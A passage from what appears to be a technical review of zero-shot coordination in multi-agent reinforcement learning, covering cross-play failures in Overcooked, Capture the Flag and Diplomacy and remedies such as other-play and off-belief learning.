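Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for their results. The clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it encounters more situations in the kitchen. That exposure alone may explain the improvement, in which case any sufficiently erratic partner would have worked as well. In the formula above, replacing the copy with the clone changes both $d$ and $Q$, so the improvement could come from either.

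They think this is unlikely and give two reasons. One is that population-based training, which should also make an agent more robust, did not help. I think this is weak evidence because the population had only three members, which shared the same network design and were trained together.

The planner is better evidence that wrong expectations about a partner hurt coordination. It makes a fresh plan from any position, so its large loss with the proxy must come from those expectations and not from unfamiliar positions. But its expectations were extreme, and the test covered only two kitchens. Carroll and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of what self-play loses, and they suggest training one agent on many kitchens to find out.

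Gessler and colleagues ran a more direct test, which widened the range of situations each agent trained on without changing its partner. They trained ten PPO agents separately in each kitchen. At ten points during training, every agent played with every other, and the researchers saved every tenth position from those games. Each agent then resumed training with a copy of itself, but every training game now started from a randomly chosen saved position. Total training time was the same as for ordinary self-play, and no agent trained with a different one.

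The table gives average scores with an agent's own copy and in cross-play, where a soup is worth 20.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: cross-play | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
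| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary agents performed about as well with strangers as with their copies. In Forced Coordination, varied starts closed nearly the whole gap between the two. In Counter Circuit, ordinary agents delivered about eight soups with their copies and three with strangers, and varied starts raised the number with strangers to seven. Many pairs of ordinary agents made only a few deliveries in Coordination Ring, and some failed completely in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but no pair failed completely with varied starts.

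Based on these scores, Gessler and colleagues blame unfamiliar positions for most of the failure. The scores suggest that these positions don't explain all of it, because agents still score higher with their own copies than in cross-play, by 44 points in Counter Circuit and 71 in Coordination Ring. The second gap is partly due to some agents finding faster routines and scoring around 300 with their copies. The cross-play score of 198 is close to the 214 points that ordinary agents earn with their own copies, so the failure looks almost fully repaired.

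More practice can settle which way the cooks walk round a ring because, unlike the swerving robots, they can watch each other. If the partner has already set off clockwise, an agent that has practised both directions can do the same. Two such agents get in each other's way only when they commit to opposite directions at the same moment.

This experiment is limited as evidence about people. The saved positions came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test, so each agent had practised the sort of position its future partners create, but a person would create different ones. Success with other agents may not carry over to people. In Cramped Room, separately trained agents lose only 2 points when paired with each other, yet the agents that Carroll's group had put online failed when there were a few stray plates. The experiment also does not rule out a benefit from human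 data, because it did not compare varied starts with using a clone as practice partner.

### Kitchens that require communication

Gessler and colleagues argue that Overcooked is a poor test of zero-shot coordination if wider practice solves most of it. Researchers still use the game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, includes all five original kitchens in its tests. Gessler and colleagues propose a replacement, OvercookedV2, which makes the cooks depend on information that only one of them has. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The game has several ingredients, and only a cook standing close to a sign can see which recipe to cook. The recipe changes at random, and the cooks lose 20 points for a wrong soup.

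The new kitchens come in three types, each with a simpler and a harder version. In Grounded Coordination, the cook who can see the sign can press a button that shows the partner the recipe, for a small penalty. Self-play agents can avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, and the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct. Two strangers therefore can't rely on a fixed habit and have to work out a code while they play. In Demo Cook, the informed cook can start the soup, and the partner has to work out the recipe from the ingredients that go into the pot.

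Ordinary self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 194 when paired with copies of themselves. The next table gives the cross-play scores, including scores for other-play, where the researchers treated the ingredients as interchangeable.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 |
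| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 |

Scores vary so much between pairs that small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Agents trained from varied starts, a method that worked in the original kitchens, score below zero with unfamiliar partners wherever the two need a shared code. Recordings show partners who stop moving or repeatedly deliver the same wrong soup. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with many different partners, had the best cross-play score in four of the six kitchens, but it never scored above 46.

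The simple Demo Cook kitchen is the exception, with a rise from 36 to 112. A partner who sees an onion in the pot learns something about the recipe even without any prior agreement, just as an even-numbered bulb always means cat. Wider practice can teach an agent to interpret such actions.

### Mixed teams in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag

Two well-known projects seem to contradict this, because their agents played alongside people with apparent success. The first is OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how the program learned entirely by self-play, with copies of one network controlling all five heroes on a team. OpenAI Five beat the world champions and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

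OpenAI then let people take over some of the heroes on the program's team. It had assumed this would require special training and was surprised by how well it worked. Testers said they felt supported by the bots and learned from them. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, 18,689 players tried the cooperative mode.

These impressions and attendance figures don't measure coordination. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such teams may do well because the program is so strong individually. A bot that wins its own fights helps its team even if it doesn't respond to what the person is doing. Training may also have prepared the program for human teammates, since Berner and colleagues randomised the heroes and their equipment to help it handle the variety of human opponents. Separating these explanations would require comparing mixed teams with other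 teams of equal individual skill.

The evidence from Capture the Flag is more detailed. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and players can tag opponents to send them back to base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on randomly generated maps and drew each agent's teammates and opponents from that population. This gave the agents more varied practice than self-play does. In the tests, 40 people played in randomly mixed teams. They could not talk and did not know which players were agents.

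Two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then the mixed team had just a 5% chance of winning. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey in which participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

The agents were also much better individually. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and responded to a new opponent in about half the time. Agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second still won most of their games against strong players, so fast reactions don't fully explain their success. But navigating and choosing when to attack are individual skills too.

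The rating system that Jaderberg and colleagues used cannot tell skill from teamwork, because it treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings. Suppose a person rated $h$ and an agent rated $r$ play against two agents that are also rated $r$. One agent on each side cancels out, and the mixed team's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r-h)/400}}.$$

A 5% chance corresponds to a person rated about 510 points below the agent. That figure could come from a weak player who coordinates perfectly or from a better player who keeps getting in the agent's way. In the Forced Coordination layout, by contrast, a fast cook cannot make up for poor teamwork, because neither cook can deliver a soup without the other.

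## Incompatible alliances in Diplomacy

Diplomacy separates skill from teamwork more clearly than Dota 2 or Capture the Flag because it has both a seven-player version and a two-player version without alliances. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA for each version using self-play without human data. The two-player agent beat top human players, but the seven-player agent did slightly worse than average among programs built on human play.

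### Matching a support order

All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example of how support changes this. If France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders its army in Munich there too, neither gets in. If France also orders its army in Marseille to support the move from Paris, it outnumbers Germany two to one and takes Burgundy. Germany then needs Italy's help to keep France out. If Italy attacks Marseille, it cancels the support, and the armies in Paris and Munich stay where they are.

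A support order specifies both the unit it helps and the move that unit is making. Suppose two allies each have a unit bordering both East and West, two enemy provinces that each hold one enemy unit. One ally attacks and the other supports. As in the two-lever game, they succeed only if both choose the same province, but here their success harms another player.

Suppose a player who has learned "always West" joins a group that always attacks East. The newcomer's joint attacks all fail, whichever role it takes, so it does worse than a player who flips a coin. The others can still combine against it.

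Human players also use orders as signals. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) describes Russia ordering its army in St. Petersburg to support an English army's move from Paris to London. The order is impossible, and Russia gives it to suggest that France attack England. Players can also propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. An agent that has only played copies of itself has no reason to interpret such orders as signals.

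### Zero-sum games with more than two players

A fixed total score does not prevent this problem. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-player voting game in which everyone picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, each scores nothing. Otherwise, the two in the majority get half a point each and the third player loses a point. "Everyone picks 0" and "everyone picks 1" are both equilibria. A player trained on the first loses a point every round against two players trained on the second, and picking at random would still lose half a point on average. The player can break even only by finding out what the other two do, and self-play from scratch gives an agent no information about that.

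An equilibrium strategy also doesn't protect a player against others who change their strategies together. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* gives an example in which players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. If only player 1 switches to attacking player 0, it gains a point from player 0 but loses one to player 2, so it has no net gain. If both switch, each gains a point and player 0 loses two, even though player 0 is still playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

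Self-play has nevertheless worked in six-player poker. Anthony and colleagues point out that poker players often fold early until only two remain, and that the rules forbid collusion. More generally, the *Guarantees* paper states that self-play strategies still perform well against players they didn't train with if the game is close to a collection of separate two-player contests and an equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium in each contest. Support orders violate the first condition. In the East and West example, the defender's loss depends on whether the two allies' orders match, so it can't be split into a loss to the attacker plus a loss to the supporter.

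### How DORA learns

A Diplomacy player may command up to 17 units, with an average of 26 valid orders each, and often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders in a turn. No program can examine them all, so DORA uses two neural networks to narrow the search. The value network estimates the score each player can expect from a position, and the proposal network suggests sets of orders to consider.

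On each turn in training, the program draws 250 suggestions per player and keeps the 50 that the proposal network rates most likely. It then treats the turn as a small game in which each player picks one of its 50 candidates and the value network scores the resulting position.

The program uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium of this small game. All players start by choosing among their candidates at random. After each of 256 rounds, the program records how much better or worse each candidate would have done than the player's current mix of candidates. In the next round, the player chooses candidates in proportion to their accumulated advantage and ignores those that have none. The average of these mixes is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in a game with seven players.

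The result trains both networks. The proposal network learns to suggest the orders that the equilibrium uses, and the value network moves towards the equilibrium's expected score:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\, V(f(s,a))\Big).$$

Here $\sigma(a)$ is the probability that the players jointly choose the orders $a$, and $f(s,a)$ is the position those orders lead to. The reward is $r$, the step size is $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. Seven players with 50 candidate orders each have nearly 800 billion joint choices, so in the full game the program estimates the sum from a sample.

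The agent can't learn from good orders that its proposal network never suggests. In one game against a person, only two of Austria's more than 4 million possible sets of orders would dislodge a French army and block its retreat to the east. The agent, playing France, evaluated neither and rated its position as strong. Human players soon spotted the danger.

DORA therefore adds a search based on the double oracle method. It takes a promising set of orders from the current equilibrium and randomly changes the orders of units around one place on the map. In training, it generates 1,000 such variations for a player and tests each against the other players' equilibrium strategies. If the best variation improves the player's expected score by more than 0.04, the program adds it to the candidates and computes the equilibrium again, for up to six rounds. In the two-player game, this search raised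 the agent's rating by 96 Elo points, equivalent to an expected score of about 63% against the version without it. Trying completely random orders instead added only 29 points.

### France against Austria

For the two-player test, Bakhtin and colleagues invited top players of this variant from webdiplomacy.net. The five who took part ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th there and could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 games as France, for an overall score of 87%. France is the harder side and often wins only about a third of games between equally strong agents.

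Some of that score was luck, because DORA draws its orders at random from a mix. The researchers estimated the luck by comparing the value of the orders it drew with the average value of the mix, given what the opponent had done. For example, if DORA had a 60% chance of choosing orders worth 2 and a 40% chance of choosing orders worth −3, the mix was worth 0, so drawing the first orders counted as 2 points of luck. Subtracting the luck favours neither side on average, and it lowered DORA's score to 78%.

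The agent was still far from an exact equilibrium. An opponent trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5% of games, much as specially trained opponents beat KataGo. But strong human players with unlimited practice did not find a way to exploit it.

### One against six

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new DORA agent with a smaller network and tested it against two programs that had learned from people. Paquette and colleagues built the first, DipNet, by behavioural cloning on more than 150,000 human games. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe the second, SearchBot, in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. SearchBot also imitates people, but before each turn it uses regret matching to compute an equilibrium among likely human moves. It therefore chooses orders much like DORA does, with the main difference that its candidate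 moves and values come from human games rather than self-play.

In each game, one copy of a program played six copies of another. The table gives the lone player's average score, where an equal share among the seven players is 14.3%. The last agent started from human play and then trained by self-play.

| Lone player | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
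|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scores 11.0% when it plays alone against six copies of SearchBot, and SearchBot scores 1.1% alone against six copies of DORA. If the two agents differed only in skill, the better one should score above 14.3% when alone. Being alone is not a handicap in itself, because a lone player could average 14.3% by playing exactly as the other six do.

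SearchBot's 1.1% is stronger evidence than DORA's 11.0% because it is far below parity, while DORA's score is only modestly below it, with a standard error of 1.5 points. But SearchBot's low score does not prove that DORA plays well. Anthony and colleagues warn that a group of agents could follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it, which would make them hard to beat even if they were poor players.

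DORA scored 22.8% against DipNet, which is clearly better than average even without copies of itself in the game, though well below SearchBot's 49.4%. Gray and colleagues had two human players, the top finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, face six DipNets in 35 games. The two players averaged 39.1%.

Weak tactics may explain part of DORA's shortfall. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent from scratch without double oracle, then continued its training with double oracle. Its score rose from 3.5% to 8.0% against six SearchBots, and from 13.6% to 21.9% against six DipNets. Better tactics thus helped considerably even with unfamiliar players, and further progress of this kind might have raised DORA's score above 14.3%.

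### Two runs of the same program

A second training run of DORA used a different random seed. One run scored 7.5% alone among six copies of the other, and 3.2% with the roles reversed. Two runs of similar skill with compatible strategies would each have scored about 14.3%. A difference in skill could explain one low score but not both, so I think this is the best evidence that self-play in Diplomacy can settle on incompatible ways to play.

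Anthony and colleagues trained agents with three related self-play methods, five runs each, and tested an agent from one run against six copies of an agent from another run of the same method. The single agent averaged 14.4%, 12.9% and 12.7% for the three methods, close to parity. All the runs started from an imitation of human play, and at least some of the moves the agents considered throughout training came from that imitation. This shared starting point probably kept the runs compatible, although the learning methods and scoring rules also differed from DORA's.

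Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each DORA run approaches a different equilibrium. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish that any run is close to an equilibrium, since regret matching isn't guaranteed to approach one with seven players. The researchers also didn't count how often support orders failed to match. Some of the loss could come from unfamiliar positions, as in Overcooked, because the value network was trained only on positions that arise among DORA's own copies.

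DORA's search computes a new plan every turn, but this does not remove either problem, because the plan assumes that the other six players choose from the same candidates and judge positions with the same value network. That assumption holds only when the other six are copies of DORA. The coupled planner in Overcooked failed with the human proxy for much the same reason.

### Starting from human play

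Training on human games first is one way to steer self-play towards human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues did this with both networks, then continued with the same kind of self-play as DORA, without double oracle. The table shows how a single copy of each agent scored against six copies of each program. In the "frozen" version, the proposal network that supplied candidate moves during training games stayed fixed.

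| Human proposal network in training games | Training updates | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| Updated | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| Frozen | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| Frozen | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| Frozen | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

Updating the proposal network creates a feedback loop. The equilibrium search can choose only from orders the proposal network generates, and the network then learns to generate the orders the search chose. If the agents stop using a common human move, it gradually disappears from the candidates for all seven players. The value network then learns to evaluate positions among players who never make that move. Freezing the proposal network breaks the loop, because every player in the training games keeps choosing from moves that people are likely to make.

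Freezing cannot stop the drift completely. A set of human-like moves still allows many patterns of play, and the value network can come to favour one that people don't use. This would explain why the frozen version also got worse with more training, falling from 36.3% to 28.4% against SearchBot. Stopping early keeps the initial gains in strength and avoids some of the later drift.

The researchers trained a second copy of the proposal network alongside the frozen human network, but used it only in the tests. This worked better than also using the human network in the tests, which scored 25.7% against SearchBot after 50,000 updates. The agent therefore benefits from what it learns about good moves, provided those moves don't feed back into its training games.

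Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) measured the drift more directly by having agents predict the moves in about 630 human games that they had not trained on. As training went on, both DORA and the version with updated proposals moved away from human play. Later work, including piKL (*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, 2021) and the agent Diplodocus, counters this by penalising departures from an anchor policy.

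Paquette and colleagues had seen an earlier sign of this problem when they continued DipNet's training with self-play. The share of support orders that went to other players' units rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of these that made the difference between success and failure fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Anthony and colleagues found that an agent trained by the same self-play method supported other players less often than the imitation agent, but that the other player made the matching move more often. The fall in decisive support therefore does not mean that the orders matched less often. Copies of one agent may match each other's orders well but waste their support on attacks that need no help.

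Starting from human play gave the agent habits that worked with human-trained programs but were of little use with DORA. Its best frozen version scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs, and DORA did no better against it.

### Programs in place of people

Tests between programs are easy to repeat hundreds of times and can show that two ways of playing are incompatible, but they are less informative about how an agent would do with people. SearchBot, for example, is stronger than most human players, with an average score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net. Six SearchBots are therefore probably tougher opponents than six ordinary people, so DORA's 11.0% against them could underestimate its score with people.

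Six copies of one program also coordinate more closely than six strangers would. The two human experts averaged 5.7% against six SearchBots and scored only in their five games as France. The 2022 paper also reports a looser test, in which each of the other six players was drawn at random from a varied pool of agents. DORA averaged 13%, the version with updated proposals 15% and the frozen version 20%. The order is the same as against SearchBot, but the gaps are much smaller.

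Programs are also a poor guide to how people respond to strange play. DipNet correctly predicts a player's complete set of orders only 23.5% of the time, even in ordinary human games, and DORA may lead it into positions that people never reach. A person who sees an odd move can wonder what it was for and adjust, within a game or over several. Neither program learns from one game to the next, while people, according to Anthony and colleagues, could exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. Such adjustment might help DORA find allies or help its opponents defeat it, and tests against fixed programs cannot show which. DORA averaged 13% in 50 tournament games against people and ranked 32nd of 43, though with a standard error of 3 points, its true average could be slightly above parity.

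## Removing arbitrary choices without human data

Data from human games helped some of the Diplomacy agents, but several methods try to make agents compatible with human partners without it. Most of these change the training objective so that a private convention no longer increases the agents' reward.

### Other-play

In other-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. The labels can change only in ways that leave the game itself the same, so the method starts from an exact definition of a symmetry. Let $\phi$ be a one-to-one relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations. It is a symmetry if

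$$P(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(a)) = P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad R(\phi(s),\phi(a),\phi(s')) = R(s,a,s'),$$

and the same holds for the probability of each observation. Here $P$ is the probability that actions $a$ turn state $s$ into state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with its goal at the centre. Swapping left and right changes nothing, provided that the actions "go left" and "go right" swap too. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways to rearrange the colours.

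A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If $\pi$ plays its first card after a red hint, and $\phi$ swaps red and blue, then $\phi(\pi)$ plays its first card after a blue hint. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, the score of the two policies as they stand. Other-play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries and each is equally likely.

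A code could use each of the five colours to mean that the partner should play a different one of its five cards. This code works perfectly in self-play. In other-play, the partner reads the hints through a random rearrangement of the colours, so a red hint is equally likely to make it play any of the five cards. The code then conveys nothing, so the agent scores more with hints that mean the same thing under any rearrangement. Averaging over random rearrangements also leads other-play to choose the 0.9 lever in the lever game.

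Only one player's policy changes in the objective, but the effect is the same as relabelling both. Relabelling both players in the same way leaves their score unchanged, so

$$J(\pi^1,\phi_2(\pi^2)) = J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\,\phi_1\phi_2(\pi^2)).$$

For any fixed $\phi_1$, the combination $\phi_1\phi_2$ runs through every symmetry exactly once as $\phi_2$ does. It is therefore just another random symmetry, independent of $\phi_1$, and averaging gives

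$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_2(\pi^2)).$$

The right-hand side is the score of two players who each draw a relabelling at random before the game and keep it throughout, so each plays a uniform mixture of all the relabelled versions of its policy. Two designers who share no names for the colours are in this position, since each one's agent may meet any relabelled version of the other's. Other-play looks for the policy whose mixture scores highest. Hu and colleagues conclude that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

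At the start of each Hanabi training game, the program randomly rearranges the colours separately for each player. One player may see red cards as blue while the other sees them as green. If the first player chooses "hint blue", the game carries out a red hint, and the partner sees a hint about green. Each rearrangement lasts for the whole game, so players can still tell which cards belong to the same stack. The learning method needs no other change.

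Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD, with and without the card-prediction task, and again trained 12 agents with varied network designs for each combination.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

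Other-play adds almost 13 points to SAD's cross-play score and takes only 0.04 off its self-play score. SAD's colour codes therefore greatly lowered its score with unfamiliar partners while adding almost nothing to its score with the partners it trained with. Card prediction alone helps slightly more than other-play alone, although it makes no use of symmetries, and combining the two works better than either. Network size also affects cross-play. Other-play agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while those with larger networks learned more varied strategies and scored lower.

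### Conventions that survive the shuffle

Shuffling the colours removes only conventions that treat the colours differently. One agent trained by SAD with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not change that rule, so other-play does not discourage it. Nor would it discourage a rule that any colour hint means "play your first card", and two agents with these different rules would misread all of each other's colour hints. Other-play also does not remove codes based on rank hints, because the ranks have a fixed order and no symmetry swaps them.

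Hu and colleagues assumed that a single policy maximises the other-play objective. Treutlein and colleagues show with a small game that several incompatible policies can. Two players face two levers and pull twice. Each match earns 1 point and each mismatch costs 1, and after the first pull both players see what the other chose. Without shared labels, they can only choose at random the first time. If they match, both can repeat their choice or both can switch, and either rule guarantees a second match. If they miss, they can only guess again. Both rules therefore have an expected score of

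$$\tfrac12(1+1)+\tfrac12(-1+0)=0.5,$$

which is the highest that other-play allows. But if one player repeats and the other switches, the expected score is

$$\tfrac12(1-1)+\tfrac12(-1+0)=-0.5.$$

No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so the objective does not favour either, and different training runs learned different ones. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain why SAD with other-play still scores more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play. A convention like the rule about the fifth card would cause such a gap.

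Treutlein and colleagues propose a tie-break for choosing among policies trained with other-play. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, uses a fixed formula to assign each a value, and keeps the policy with the highest value. The formula is a neural network with random weights that all the designers share, applied to game records in a form that does not depend on labels. Agents chosen this way scored close to the optimum when paired with each other. They also prove that the method is optimal when designers can agree on an algorithm but not on labels.

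Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem itself is badly stated. A shared set of random weights is also an arbitrary convention, and a person playing the lever game does not know it. A preference for simple rules would at least give a reason to choose "repeat". In another of their games, no tie-break leads to sensible play. One player has an extra task in the last round, and the best other-play policies use this difference to decide which player gives way after a mismatch, though the choice is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random after a mismatch, but that policy scores lower, so a tie-break among the top-scoring policies can never select it.

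Their revised problem lets designers share the general idea of an algorithm but no code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. The 11 versions of other-play that Wolski and colleagues compared come close to this setting, and agents from different versions did as well together as agents from the same version. But this team had started with 22 versions and dropped half because their agents scored too low even with their own partners.

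### Learned symmetries and random play

Other-play also needs someone to supply the symmetries. That is easy in Hanabi, but Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, consider it impractical in complex environments, where symmetries are hard to list in advance. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, let the agents learn them instead. They also loosen the definition, so that a relabelling only has to turn the best self-play policies into others that score equally well. This includes every ordinary symmetry, as well as some relabellings that alter the rules of the game. For example, an expected-return symmetry can swap two ways of coordinating that lead through different positions to the same total reward, which an ordinary symmetry cannot do.

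In Hanabi, each agent first trains six ordinary self-play policies, then picks 64 random pairs of actions to swap. For each swap, it trains a network to alter what the policies observe so that they still score well with the two actions swapped. It keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the scores and uses them for other-play. The table shows the results for agents trained with PPO.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
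|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| PPO with other-play, 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| PPO with other-play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Eleven learned relabellings did far better than the full list of colour symmetries, which suggests that most of the remaining failures did not come from colours. However, other-play started from a weak base in this comparison. Forkel and colleagues used PPO alone, with a larger reward for randomness in training, and set a new best score for cross-play between seeds in Hanabi.

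A single pull of two levers, with 1 point for a match and nothing for a miss, shows why randomness helps. Suppose an agent receives a bonus for randomness with weight $\alpha$, and its partner pulls left with probability $p$. The agent then does best to pull left with probability $1/(1+e^{-(2p-1)/\alpha})$. Since the partner is a copy, training can settle only where

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2p-1)/\alpha}}.$$

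If $\alpha$ is less than one half, there is a solution on each side of $p=0.5$, and the agents reach one of them by chance. If $\alpha$ is one half or more, $p=0.5$ is the only solution, so a small initial lean disappears. A large bonus can also prevent useful coordination. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues' results suggest that a bonus large enough to remove arbitrary choices stops the agents from coordinating at all.

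The learned symmetries were less impressive in OvercookedV2. Muglich and colleagues tested them in the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, where the average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8. The gap between self-play and cross-play, which they describe as much smaller, shrank mainly because the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. A soup is worth 20 points, so the new agents delivered little even in self-play.

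The learned symmetries also do not solve Treutlein and colleagues' two-lever game, since no relabelling of actions and observations maps "repeat" to "switch". Adding a third lever removes the problem. After a mismatch, both players can choose the one unused lever. After a match, two levers are unused, so repeating is the only safe choice. Other-play finds this policy, which averages 4/3 matches in two rounds. It succeeds because the game happens to contain a unique option. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues more generally that removing arbitrary conventions is not enough for agents to know what to coordinate on, and adds a signal based on where both agents direct their attention.

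### Off-belief learning

A private code helps only if the partner draws conclusions from it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) removes the code by controlling those conclusions. The method begins with a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that moves at random. Before each move, the new agent works out what the hidden cards would probably be if $\pi_0$ had chosen every past move. It then picks the action that leads to the best result if all future moves come from the new policy, $\pi_1$.

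Let $\tau^i$ be what player $i$ has seen and done so far, and let $\tau$ be a full history, including the hidden cards. The belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)$ is the probability of $\tau$ if $\pi_0$ made the past moves. The value of action $a$ is

$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\cdot\mid\tau^i)}\big[R(s,a)+V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big],$$

where $s$ is the current state in $\tau$, $\tau'$ is the history after the action, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the expected score from there if everyone follows $\pi_1$. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

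$$\pi_1(a\mid\tau^i)=\frac{e^{Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a'\mid\tau^i)/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how much randomness remains, and a value near zero means the agent nearly always takes the best action.

A green hint at the start of a Hanabi game shows the effect of off-belief learning. Suppose the hint points out one card in the player's hand, and the player sees no green cards in the partner's hand. The card is then one of the ten green cards in the deck, three of which are 1s. Only a 1 is playable, because the table is empty. A partner who moves at random is as likely to point out a green 5 as a green 1, so the hint reveals only the colour, and the card is playable with probability 3/10. A player who shares the convention "a colour hint means play" would put the probability at 1. The off-belief agent will usually wait for more information.

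Its partner plans for this and, to get a green 1 played, can give the hint "1" instead, since every 1 is playable on an empty table, whatever its colour. Off-belief agents can therefore still choose hints for their effect, but they can't attach private meanings to them. A red hint cannot come to mean "play your first card", because under the random-policy belief, a red hint that doesn't point out the first card shows only that the card is not red.

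This kind of play is called grounded because it relies only on facts that the rules guarantee. Hu and colleagues prove that any starting policy that ignores private information leads to the best grounded policy as $T$ approaches zero. They also prove that a given starting policy and positive temperature always produce the same $\pi_1$. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The beliefs depend only on $\pi_0$, so the values of the last move are fixed, which fixes the policy there. That fixes the values of the move before, and so on back to the first move. This argument doesn't work for self-play, because what a move reveals there depends on a policy that is still changing.

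The proof holds only if players take turns. If both act at once, there are again two answers to which lever to pull. Designers can put simultaneous moves in an artificial order, but the order they choose may change the result.

### Adding inference one level at a time

Grounded agents miss a good deal. If partners tend to give useful hints, the fact that they gave one is itself informative. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of the random policy, which produces a level-2 agent, and continue upwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a level-1 agent gives the green hint four times as often when the card is playable. A level-2 agent would then put the probability at

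$$\frac{3\times4}{3\times4+7\times1}\approx0.63.$$

The inference comes from what a sensible partner would do, and two separately trained agents should both make it.

Training such agents in Hanabi starts with training a network to guess a player's hand on the assumption that $\pi_0$ made the past moves. At each step, the learning agent samples a possible hand from this network, simulates its own move and the partner's reply with that hand, and learns from the result. This requires a simulator that can start from any position.

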